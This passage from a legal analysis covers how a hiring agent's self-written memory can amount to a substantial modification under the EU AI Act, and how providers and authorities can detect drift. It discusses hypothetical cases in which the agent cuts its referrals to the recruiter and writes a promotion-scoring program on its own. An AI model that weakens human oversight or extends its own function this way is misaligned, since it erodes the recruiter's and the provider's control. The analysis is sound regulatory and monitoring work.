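Suppose that 25% of the women and 10% of the men have a long career gap, and that the rule lets 10% of applicants with a gap onto the shortlist, against 34% of the others. The rule then favours men by 0.15 × 0.24, or 3.6 percentage points. If the agent already favoured men by 2 points before sale, the total of about 5.6 exceeds the limit of 5 in the bounded declaration. If it instead favoured women by 2 points, it now favours men by only about 1.6 and passes the test, although it treats people with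 career gaps equally badly in both cases.

That second starting point is realistic for recent models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) audited language models acting as HR screeners by comparing call-backs for matched applications that differed in the applicant's apparent race or sex. It covered 14 models for race and 13 for sex, with over 24,000 paired postings per model. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured men by 1.92 percentage points and white applicants by 2.12. The models from 2024 onwards either favoured women or showed no gap. On race, they either showed no significant gap or favoured Black applicants, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points. The audit indicates where an agent may start, but it did not test memory. To measure the rule's effect, the provider has to compare rankings with and without the rule, because the final gap can hide that effect.

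Differences of a point or two also need careful interpretation. *Beyond the Name* (2026), which tested nine open-weight models on 620 counterfactual résumés, warns that auditors can mistake an effect of the test format, such as the order of the options, for bias.

A provider might defend the rule as a gain in accuracy, but it would have little evidence. *BiasLab* (2026) tested ten models on the claim that candidates with an employment gap perform as well on the job as those without, and on the opposite claim. All ten leaned towards equal performance overall, with scores from +0.34 for DeepSeek V3.2 to +1.78 for GPT-5.2. A penalty for gaps is therefore more likely to come from the memory than from the model. *BiasLab* does not call this leaning a bias, because its developers knew of no published study establishing whether the two groups perform equally once hired.

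*Let's Get You Hired* (2025) studied job seekers who tried out a multi-agent recruitment system. One participant asked whether a two-year break for childbirth would change her chances, and it would if the agent had this rule in its memory.

#### What follows

With the bounded declaration, the software should refuse the rule or, if the filter misses the wording, discard the rule after the tests. If the rule takes effect anyway and the gender gap passes 5 points, the rule is a substantial modification on every reading. With the open declaration, a new assessment is required on the better reading but not on the literal one. In both cases, the duty of correction in Article 20 also applies.

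Deleting the rule is the quickest correction. The Act does not settle whether a modification still requires a new assessment after the provider has undone it, but there would be little point in assessing a rule that no longer exists. The employer should reconsider the applicants whom the agent marked down while the rule was in place.

An employer can reach a similar result without the agent's memory, by changing the scoring weights. In Schnurr's variant where this happens, the risk profile may shift although the code and training data stay the same. But a vendor that offered a slider for how much continuous employment counts would have had to assess the slider's effect at its highest setting.

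The audit of HR screeners is also relevant to his variant in which the vendor swaps the underlying model. Even among OpenAI's models, the race gap went from 2.12 points in favour of white applicants (2023) to 0.61 points in favour of Black applicants (2024), and then to none (2026). A provider that puts a new model under an old memory therefore cannot rely on its earlier test results, even if no entry changes. According to Schnurr, whether the swap is a substantial modification depends on whether the first assessment anticipated it. A sensible plan would name the tests that the new model must pass with customers' memories loaded.

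### A skill that uses a new source of data

The fourth entry is a script that looks up each applicant on a professional networking site and raises the scores of those whom former colleagues recommend. The script changes the system because it adds code that can reorder any list of applicants.

Neither declaration covers the script. The open one does not mention new sources, and the bounded one allows scripts only for dates and durations. But the provider could have foreseen the script. If the networking site had been on the agent's documented list of tools and the provider had tested rankings that used the site, the same script might be acceptable.

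The main requirement at stake is accuracy under Article 15. The script may find the wrong person with the same name, and it gives nothing to a good warehouse worker who has no profile. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a related problem, retrieval bias, in which search tools favour material that is well documented, recent and in a well-resourced language. The bias checks under Article 10 do not help, because the provider's data sets contained nothing from the site. The instructions may also be out of date, since Article 13 requires them to specify the input data when appropriate.

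If a new risk is enough to "affect" compliance, the provider must reassess the agent or remove the script, but if only a breach counts, it need do neither until a test finds a fault. Schnurr lists additional data sources among the system-level changes that may alter a system's risks, which favours the view that a new risk is enough.

Prevention is easier than either. Nannini and colleagues argue that a written instruction is not a security control, and that a tool's interface should not offer forbidden actions. If an agent has no connection to the site, it cannot write a working script that uses the site.

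### A rule that sends fewer cases to the recruiter

The fifth entry reads "Do not ask the recruiter about conflicting dates unless they differ by more than a year." The agent wrote it after a recruiter complained about too many queries. The rule changes the system because the agent now handles later applicants differently. A test that compares only rankings could miss this change, since the order of the applicants may stay the same.

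The bounded declaration bars any instruction about when to consult the recruiter. The open declaration refers to rankings, so it hardly covers referrals, even if read generously.

The change affects the human oversight requirement, though the provider has a reasonable defence. Nannini and colleagues point out that Article 14 does not require human intervention before every decision. The amount of oversight it requires depends on the risk that remains after the provider's other measures. The recruiter in Lyon still sees each ranking and can overrule it. The answer therefore depends on whether the first assessment counted the agent's queries among its oversight measures. If it did, the agent has weakened a measure that the provider relied on to show compliance.

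Suppose the agent used to refer 60 of every 1,000 applications to the recruiter, who corrected the ranking in 20 of them. Under the new rule it refers 15. If the other 45 need correction as often as the original 60 did, about 15 wrong rankings per 1,000 are no longer referred. If none of the 45 needs correction, the recruiter loses nothing and has more time for difficult cases. The agent's only evidence is that somebody was annoyed, which doesn't show how many of the 45 need correction.

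If the queries formed part of the assessed safeguards, the rule is probably a substantial modification, and the provider should delete the rule or reassess the agent. The provider could also move the threshold for referrals into program code that the agent cannot edit. This would follow Nannini and colleagues' advice to build oversight as an external constraint, not only as an instruction to the model.

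### A skill that scores staff for promotion

The sixth entry is a program that scores current employees for promotion from their performance reviews and attendance records. It resembles Schnurr's main hiring case, in which the HR department reconfigures the system, and which is likely a substantial modification if the change was unforeseen. The difference is that the agent wrote this program itself, perhaps after a manager asked one question about a colleague.

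The program adds a function to the system, which the bounded declaration does not permit. Under the open declaration, the provider could argue that promotions are among the employer's needs, but this would hurt its case, because it would then have sold a tool for staff decisions without assessing it for that use. The exception for learning does not apply either, because scoring staff is a new function, not a new way of ranking applicants.

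While the program sits unused in memory, the agent's purpose arguably stays the same. Once the HR director bases promotions on the scores, it is hard to deny that the purpose has changed from recruitment (point 4(a) of Annex III) to decisions about existing workers (point 4(b)). Accuracy also suffers, because nobody has validated the agent on attendance records. Someone must then carry out a new assessment or stop the use, and an employer that knowingly adopted the scores will probably have become the provider.

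Schnurr's variant with wider job roles is harder to judge, because the system stays within a single listed use. The Lyon agent's intended purpose includes its context of use, and the documents name shop and warehouse jobs. Ranking candidates for finance director would clearly leave that context, while ranking delivery drivers might not. The provider would also need to check whether its evidence of accuracy covers the new jobs.

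### Four hundred harmless entries

The seventh item is a collection of four hundred entries, such as "The Lille shop is busiest on Saturday mornings" and "Two good hires had worked in bakeries." A reviewer would approve each entry on its own, but together they change who reaches the shortlist.

Suppose that only one entry in twenty alters the shortlist, each time by replacing one woman with an equally qualified man. The provider's test set contains 1,000 equally qualified applicants of each sex, so each replacement lowers the share of women shortlisted by 0.1 points and raises the share of men by the same amount. Twenty replacements widen the gap by 4 points, from 2 to 6. The effects of real entries would interact, so they would not simply add up.

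Whether the collection is a change to the system depends on whether its entries are judged separately or together. Taken separately, 380 of the entries have no effect on the test, and the rest barely matter. But the whole memory is one large change compared with the agent that the provider first assessed. Judging the entries together is the better reading of Article 3(23), as it is for a series of small updates, but not the only possible one.

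The open declaration sets no limit that would stop the drift. Under the bounded declaration, the software tests each new entry with all the others loaded, and it would reject roughly the 320th entry, when the sixteenth replacement takes the gap to 5.2 points. That entry is no worse than many before it, and deleting it leaves the agent right at its limit, so the provider should treat the rejection as a reason to review the whole memory.

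The shift affects the duties in Article 15 to perform consistently and to control feedback loops. A filter that reads entries one at a time would not catch it. Ma and colleagues describe an audit prompt that has a second model check a retrieved memory fragment for bias and attach a warning if it finds any, but none of the four hundred entries would trigger a warning.

Some entries may concern individual applicants, such as "Withdrew late last time." *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* defines memory bias as an inference that an agent draws once and carries into every later interaction, so that it keeps treating a mistake as a fact about the person. Such a note does not modify the system, because the standard for other applicants stays the same, but it can harm that applicant every time she reapplies.

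If the entries count together, the provider needs a new assessment or a smaller memory, but someone has to measure the shift first. There is no single faulty rule to delete, so the provider may have to restore an earlier copy of the memory and lose useful lessons along with the bias.

Schnurr's retraining variant is the nearest comparison, because performance may also shift between demographic groups without anyone choosing that. He would generally keep routine changes like this outside the regime, perhaps subject to his periodic check. Retraining, however, produces a new version that the retailer can test before using it.

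### Which answers depend on a disputed reading?

Under the most lenient readings in the table, only proven breaches count, a general description of learning qualifies as foresight, each memory entry is judged on its own, and the purpose is tied closely to the provider's documents. Under the strictest readings, the opposite holds on each point, and any difference in compliance counts, even an improvement. The table assumes that each memory entry takes effect and that the provider filed the bounded declaration unless another is named.

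| Entry | Most lenient readings | Best overall reading | Strictest readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager's Fridays | No | No | No |
| Summary format | No | No | Possibly |
| Career gaps, open declaration | No | Yes | Yes |
| Career gaps, bounded declaration | Yes, if the gender gap passes 5 points | Yes | Yes |
| New source of data | Only if tests find a breach | Yes | Yes |
| Fewer referrals | Only if tests find a breach | Yes, if the assessment relied on the referrals | Yes |
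| Promotion scores, once in use | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Four hundred entries | No | Yes | Yes |

Only the Friday note gets the same answer under every reading. The promotion scores come close, because even on a lenient reading a deployer can modify a system's purpose, as Article 25 assumes. The summary format gets a "possibly" because a clearer summary makes oversight slightly easier, which affects compliance. Requiring a new assessment for five bullet points would be absurd, and that counts against the reading that leads to it.

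As the two rows on career gaps show, under the lenient readings the same rule would require a new assessment if the provider had set limits and tests, but not if it had written one vague sentence. A court would have good reason to avoid that result, since it would reward providers for documenting as little as possible.

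## How can a provider or an authority detect a substantial modification made through memory?

A provider can detect such a modification if it keeps a dated record of each copy's memory and regularly runs the agent, with that memory loaded, on the test cases it used before sale. Without the record, nobody can later tell whether memory, a new model or chance changed a ranking. A small test can still miss a real change, and a good result does not cover entries the agent writes afterwards.

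### What the Act requires the provider to record

*Article 12*, in the European Commission's official online text of the AI Act, requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant for "identifying situations that may result in" a risk or a substantial modification. The updated copy of the Act published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, has the same wording, so the Digital Omnibus did not weaken this duty.

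A log that contains only applications and rankings would hardly be enough for the hiring agent, because writing a memory entry is what may result in a substantial modification. The log should show when the agent wrote each entry, during which task, and when anyone changed or deleted it. This is an inference, because Article 12 does not mention memory and requires only a level of traceability appropriate to the intended purpose. An agent that sorts documents by format could reasonably log less than one that ranks people.

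Articles 17 and 72 cover what the provider does with the logs. Article 17 requires the provider's quality management system to include procedures for managing modifications. Article 72 requires the provider to actively collect and analyse data on the AI system's performance throughout its life, to evaluate whether the system still complies, so waiting for complaints is not enough. Deployers may supply this data. When the memory is on an employer's own computers, the provider's software could run the tests there and send back only the scores.

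The Act requires providers and deployers to keep logs for at least six months, which is too short for detecting slow changes. If an agent's rankings shift over two years, the early logs may be gone before anyone notices, so a provider that relies on logs should keep them longer.

Technical standards should eventually add detail, but outsiders cannot read most of the relevant drafts. Nannini and colleagues reported in April 2026 that only one of the main drafts had been through public consultation. That draft, prEN 18286, covers quality management, and its clause 9.4 deals with monitoring after sale. The draft on logging and human oversight, prEN 18229-1, was still confidential, but Nannini and colleagues expect it to address the boundary between anticipated adaptation and unforeseen change. The standards bodies aimed to finish by the end of 2026.

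Official guidance on monitoring is also incomplete. According to the Council of the European Union, the Commission proposed in its 2025 Omnibus to stop prescribing a harmonised monitoring plan. IPEX, an information platform run by the EU's parliaments, lists guidelines on post-market monitoring among those the Commission is preparing.

### Why a replay needs the old memory

Suppose an applicant whom the agent ranked ninth in March complains in July. The agent had 150 memory entries in March and has 300 now. If the provider reruns her application now, the agent may rank her third, but the provider can learn little about the March ranking from that result. To check that ranking, the provider has to load the agent's memory from March, together with the competing applications, model version, instructions and search settings from that time.

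The provider can then repeat the ranking with an empty memory, running each version several times because a language model's answers vary. If she usually comes ninth with the March memory and fourth without it, the memory moved her down. To find the entry responsible, the provider can remove half the entries, see whether the effect remains, and repeat the process with the half that causes it. If a single entry is responsible, searching 150 entries takes about eight rounds, since eight halvings are enough for up to 256. The method works less well when several entries produce the effect together.

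The provider does not need to save the whole memory after every change. If the log contains each entry's text and the time of every writing and deletion, the memory at time t is

m(t) = W(t) ∖ D(t)

where W(t) is everything the agent had written by then and D(t) is everything that it or anyone else had deleted or overwritten. The log should also show which entries the software retrieved for each ranking, because an entry that stayed in the file unread cannot have influenced the result.

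Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, recommends much the same in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). It advises companies to record the inputs to a decision, the data passed between intermediate steps and the settings that control randomness, and to be able to feed them back into the agent. It attributes unrepeatable behaviour to poor control over particular implementations, not to the nature of agents. That is somewhat optimistic for an agent that uses another company's model over the internet, since that company may change or withdraw the model.

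The agent's own explanation is a poor substitute for a replay. Bristows warns that logs of a model's written reasoning may not faithfully show what drove its behaviour. An agent might attribute a low ranking to the applicant's lack of experience when a stored rule about career gaps caused it.

Old memories also create a privacy problem. An agent's memory may contain remarks about named applicants, and the AEPD expects companies to design it so that people can have their data corrected or erased. The AEPD also warns that detailed logs can turn into excessive surveillance of users. If an applicant has a note about her erased, the erasure is incomplete until the company also deletes the note from the March snapshot, but then the company can no longer replay March exactly. A reasonable compromise is to replace names with codes and delete notes on individuals early, while keeping the general rules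 that affect everyone.

### From a snapshot to a decision

Nannini and colleagues propose a minimum procedure for providers, which Bristows also recommends:

1. Save versions of the agent's tools, memory and policies at set intervals.
2. Continuously compare its behaviour with the baseline from the conformity assessment.
3. Raise an automatic alert when the difference passes a set threshold.
4. Decide, under a documented procedure, whether the change meets the definition in Article 3(23).

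They argue that without a replayable record, a provider cannot distinguish drift from the ordinary variation in an agent's answers, which would make "substantial modification" impossible to measure.

The provider of the hiring agent has to choose measures that match the ways memory could cause harm. Accuracy and the gender gap on a fixed set of applications are obvious ones. The provider could detect weaker oversight by tracking the share of doubtful cases that the agent refers to the recruiter. A change of purpose needs a different check, because an agent can be just as accurate while doing work that nobody assessed. The provider could count how many ranked people never applied for the job. In Lyon, that count would have risen from zero on the first day the agent added temporary workers.

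The alert should come before the agent reaches a legal or declared limit. If the limit for the gender gap is 5 percentage points, an alert at 4 leaves time to find the cause. The AEPD calls comparison with a fixed reference result "golden testing". The provider will occasionally need to add cases to the reference set. For example, the set may contain no delivery drivers when an employer starts hiring them. The provider should also keep the original cases so that it can still compare the current agent with the one it first assessed.

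The last step requires legal judgement. A useful record would state what changed and when, whether the first assessment foresaw it, which requirement it affects and who made the decision. The provider should also record its reasons when it decides that no new assessment is due, because an authority would most want to review those decisions.

### How many test cases are enough?

Suppose the hiring agent wrongly rejected 8% of qualified applicants in tests before sale and now wrongly rejects 11%. Each test used a separate random sample of files, where a file is one application with a known correct answer. To see whether chance could explain the rise, a statistician would divide it by its standard error:

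z = (p₂ − p₁) / √(2p̄(1 − p̄)/n)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the error rates, p̄ is their average and n is the number of files in each sample. If nothing had changed, z would fall outside the range −1.96 to 1.96 about 5% of the time.

| Files in each test | Errors before and after | z | Plausible range for the true change (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 40 and 55 | 1.6 | From a fall of 0.6 points to a rise of 6.6 |
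| 2,000 | 160 and 220 | 3.2 | A rise of 1.2 to 4.8 points |

With 500 files, the provider cannot rule out chance as the explanation. It also cannot conclude that the agent is unchanged, because the result is also consistent with a rise of more than 6 percentage points. A test of this size would miss a real rise from 8% to 11% almost two times in three. The provider would need about 1,500 files in each sample to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise.

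Running the *same* files with both memories is more efficient. Suppose the new memory corrects 5 of the original 40 errors and introduces 20 new ones, which again gives 55 errors among 500 files. The usual test for paired results ignores the files on which nothing changed:

z = (20 − 5) / √(20 + 5) = 3

The error rates and the number of files are the same as before, but chance is now an unlikely explanation. The provider can make this comparison only if it can still run the agent as it was at the first assessment. It should also repeat the runs, because some answers would differ even if the memory had not changed.

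#### False alarms across many customers

Now suppose the provider tests the copies of 200 customers separately, each at the 5% level. Even if none of them has changed, it should expect about

200 × 0.05 = 10

false alarms. With monthly tests, that makes 120 a year. Staff who investigate ten harmless copies every month may stop taking alerts seriously.

The provider can reduce false alarms by testing the flagged copies again on fresh files. About ten unchanged copies would fail the first test, and on average only one in twenty of those would fail the second. This is better than requiring stronger evidence from a single test. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a round near 5%, the provider would have to require a z of about 3.7 for each copy, and it would then miss the rise from 8% to 11% in the larger test above, where z was 3.2.

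#### What a significant result does not settle

A change in behaviour can be statistically significant without being legally significant, and vice versa. With 50,000 files in each sample, a rise in the error rate from 8.0% to 8.4% gives a z of about 2.3, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the agent may still be well within its documented limits. A rule that excludes applicants who mention a disability needs attention as soon as someone reads it, even if the test set includes too few such applicants to produce a significant result. The test can show that behaviour changed and roughly by how much, but whether the change affects compliance depends on the requirements and on the first assessment.

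A good result also covers only the memory that the provider tested. If the agent writes a harmful rule the next morning, that rule may operate until the next monthly test. If such rules appear at random times, they would operate for half a month on average. In that half month, an agent that handles 1,000 qualified applicants a month and makes three extra errors per hundred would wrongly reject about 15 more people. The bounded declaration closes this gap by keeping new entries inactive until they pass the tests.

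### Can a single index measure drift?

Nannini and colleagues point to the Agent Stability Index, which Rath introduced in a study of systems where several language-model agents work together. Rath distinguishes semantic, coordination and behavioural drift. According to Nannini and colleagues, the study shows that the decline can be measured but is not linear, and that current monitoring tools are not designed to detect this pattern.

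A provider should therefore not assume, after a few months without problems, that none will follow. The simulated customer-service agent described earlier also stayed equally safe for 60 rounds and then abruptly became less safe.

An index of this kind is more useful as an alarm that shows staff where to look than as a ready-made test for substantial modification. Coordination drift concerns how agents work together, so it has little meaning for a hiring agent that works alone. Stability is also different from compliance, since an agent that has penalised career gaps since the day of sale is stable, while one that has just stopped doing so has drifted. And if a provider combines several measures in one score, more consistent answers could hide a wider gender gap.

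Al-Tawaha and colleagues put fixed requests to saved copies of a memory, which is closer to what the hiring agent needs. A provider could use its own test applications as the requests, but it would have to measure how fair and accurate the ranking is instead of measuring privacy and security violations.

Nannini and colleagues write that there are no published tools yet that providers could use to demonstrate conformity for drift in multi-agent systems. The problems they identify with current methods include tools that behave differently from run to run, low reproducibility and heavy reliance on language models as judges, which have biases of their own. Testing a ranking agent on a fixed test set avoids some of these problems, because a program can compare the agent's shortlist with the known answers. Judging whether the agent warned a recruiter clearly enough is harder to automate.

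### Memory designs that make detection easier

A provider can reduce the need for detection by restricting what the memory may contain or influence, but each restriction removes some of the memory's benefit.

| Design | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No memory between sessions | The agent stays close to the version that the provider tested | It relearns every employer's needs in each session |
| Human approval of entries | Catches openly unlawful rules and creates a record | Takes time, and reviewers miss effects that the wording does not reveal |
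| Permitted categories | Makes the range of possible memories easier to test | Blocks useful lessons that nobody anticipated |
| Expiry dates | Limits how much can accumulate | Deletes good lessons too, and the agent may learn a bad one again |
| Rollback to an earlier memory | Stops a harmful shift quickly | Loses everything useful learned since, and does not repair past decisions |
| Periodic retesting | Measures effects directly, including combined ones | Leaves a gap between tests and produces false alarms |

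Human approval is manageable if the employer does it. At one minute per entry, reviewing 300 entries takes five hours over six months. A provider doing the same work for 400 customers would need 2,000 hours. The quality of the review is a bigger problem than the time. Bristows observes that busy teams tend to approve requests without much scrutiny, and Liang and colleagues' tests suggest that even a careful reader would often miss the harmful notes. Approval is a reasonable filter for rules about sex, health or family, but a weak defence against gradual drift.

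Deleting entries after a fixed period limits the size of the memory. An agent that writes 50 entries a month and deletes each one after three months never holds more than about 150, which makes it easier to test the agent before sale with memories of realistic size. Expiry does not stop a feedback loop, because the agent will keep learning the same lesson from a manager who keeps rejecting the same kind of applicant.

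An option in the AEPD's guidance may suit the hiring agent better than any of these alone. The guidance distinguishes memory that the organisation manages from the memory of individual users, and recommends that companies be able to exclude user memory from certain actions. A recruiter's preference for short summaries could then affect the summaries but not the ranking. Dividing the memory by case as well would keep a note about one applicant's interview out of the agent's assessment of another.

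Companies can also switch off persistent memory for particular high-risk subtasks, so that the software does not load it and the agent cannot use it. The AEPD stresses that this differs from instructing the agent to ignore what it has stored. The difference matters because Shao and colleagues found that an instruction to treat memories only as references restored just a small part of the lost safety.

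With such a division, the hiring agent could freely remember managers' diaries and preferred formats, but it could use only confirmed job requirements from memory to rank candidates. The provider would then have much less memory to test. The employer would lose the agent's guesses about what each manager likes, but those are also the entries most likely to reproduce a manager's prejudices.

The authority also suggests automatically checking for harmful, biased or contradictory entries and removing outdated ones. It wrote the guidance for organisations that process personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), so following it does not prove compliance with the AI Act. However, an employer that can already search and erase its agent's memory has done much of the work needed to comply.

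### May a provider sell an agent whose drift it cannot trace?

Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently meet the Act's requirements for logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and monitoring by the provider after sale. This conclusion amounts to a ban on selling such agents.

The word "currently" is wrong for the hiring agent, whether or not the argument is sound. The paper describes the requirements as already binding and its conclusion as current law, but elsewhere it acknowledges that the requirements apply to systems placed on the market after the applicable dates. For recruitment tools that date is now 2 December 2027, so the claim concerns what a provider may sell from then on.

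The best reply is that a provider can detect the effect of a change without being able to trace its cause. It may not know which of 300 memory entries made the agent stricter about work experience. But if it tests every new memory before use and discards any that push the agent past the limits, it still knows whether the agent complies. Similarly, doctors prescribe some medicines whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have measured their effects. Article 12 requires an appropriate level of traceability, which is less than a full explanation of every shift in the agent's behaviour.

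The reply answers a broad version of the claim but not a narrow one. If "untraceable" means that the provider can neither notice nor measure drift, the provider has no basis for saying that the agent still meets the requirements on accuracy and robustness, and it would also breach Article 72. A provider is in this position if it sells an agent with free-text memory, keeps no record of that memory and never tests the agent after sale.

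Nannini and colleagues also set a high standard for proof. They think a provider needs infrastructure that assigns every proposed action to a level of oversight and records who was notified, what that person decided and why. For a hiring agent that reads hundreds of CVs a day, this would produce a very large record of trivial steps. But they also read Article 14 as saying that oversight should be proportionate to the remaining risk, which supports keeping a lighter record of routine actions.

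Few providers would have to withdraw their agents under the narrow version, because they could start keeping snapshots, restrict the memory or switch it off instead.

### Reviewing many small changes together

Monthly tests can miss gradual drift if the provider compares each month only with the one before. Suppose the error rate rises by half a percentage point a month, from 8% to 11% over six months, and the provider tests a new sample of 2,000 files each month. Each month-to-month comparison gives a z-score between 0.5 and 0.6, which is too small to be statistically significant. Comparing the sixth month with the original assessment gives a statistically significant z-score of 3.2.

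Schnurr's proposed periodic check would catch this kind of drift if it used the original assessment as its baseline. He also suggests that numerical thresholds could make assessing changes more predictable, as long as they do not favour one technology over another. A limit on errors or on the gender gap would meet that condition, but a limit on the number of memory entries would favour agents that store a few long notes over those that store many short ones.

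The workload depends on what the review involves. If every copy needed half a day of a specialist's time each year, 400 copies would take 200 working days. A small provider could hardly spare that much time, and larger ones might remove useful memory functions to avoid the review. But Article 72 already requires the provider to monitor performance, so a review that reuses the tests from that monitoring adds little work.

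A yearly review would be enough for a system whose provider releases two updates a year, but an agent that writes 50 entries a month can change much more in a year. It would make sense for alerts to trigger additional reviews, so that a copy whose gender gap reaches 4 points in March is reviewed before December.

### What can an authority check?

National market surveillance authorities have considerable formal powers. Nannini and colleagues list access to documentation and source code, remote enforcement, and joint investigations with authorities in other member states. Providers must also hand over logs they control, and deployers must cooperate. The Act does not mention an agent's memory among the things an authority may request, though a skill stored there is code and the log of memory entries falls within Article 12.

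An authority that cannot obtain the memory would have to test the agent from outside, which is rarely practical when only one employer uses it. If the agent shortlists 34% of qualified men and 29% of equally qualified women, the authority would need to submit about 1,350 test applications for each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A chain of shops in Lyon that fills a few dozen jobs a year would notice the extra applications long before the test was complete. With a copy of the agent and its memory, the authority could run the same number of applications on its own computers without disturbing any real vacancy.

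The authority would still have to choose which copies to examine. If 20 of a provider's 400 copies have drifted and the authority checks 20 at random, it has roughly a one-in-three chance of missing all the drifted ones. It needs to check about 56 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The provider's own test results would help it choose better, if the authority reruns a few of the tests to check that the provider reported the results honestly.

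Authorities may well lack the staff for this, since their late start was one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Schnurr adds that the authorities' role in relation to notified bodies and the Commission's AI Office needs clarifying, especially when a modified system is in use in several countries. No notified body shares the work for the hiring agent, so an authority will usually learn of a change from an applicant's complaint, a worker or the provider itself. By then, the authority may be able to establish what happened only if the employer or the provider kept the old memory.
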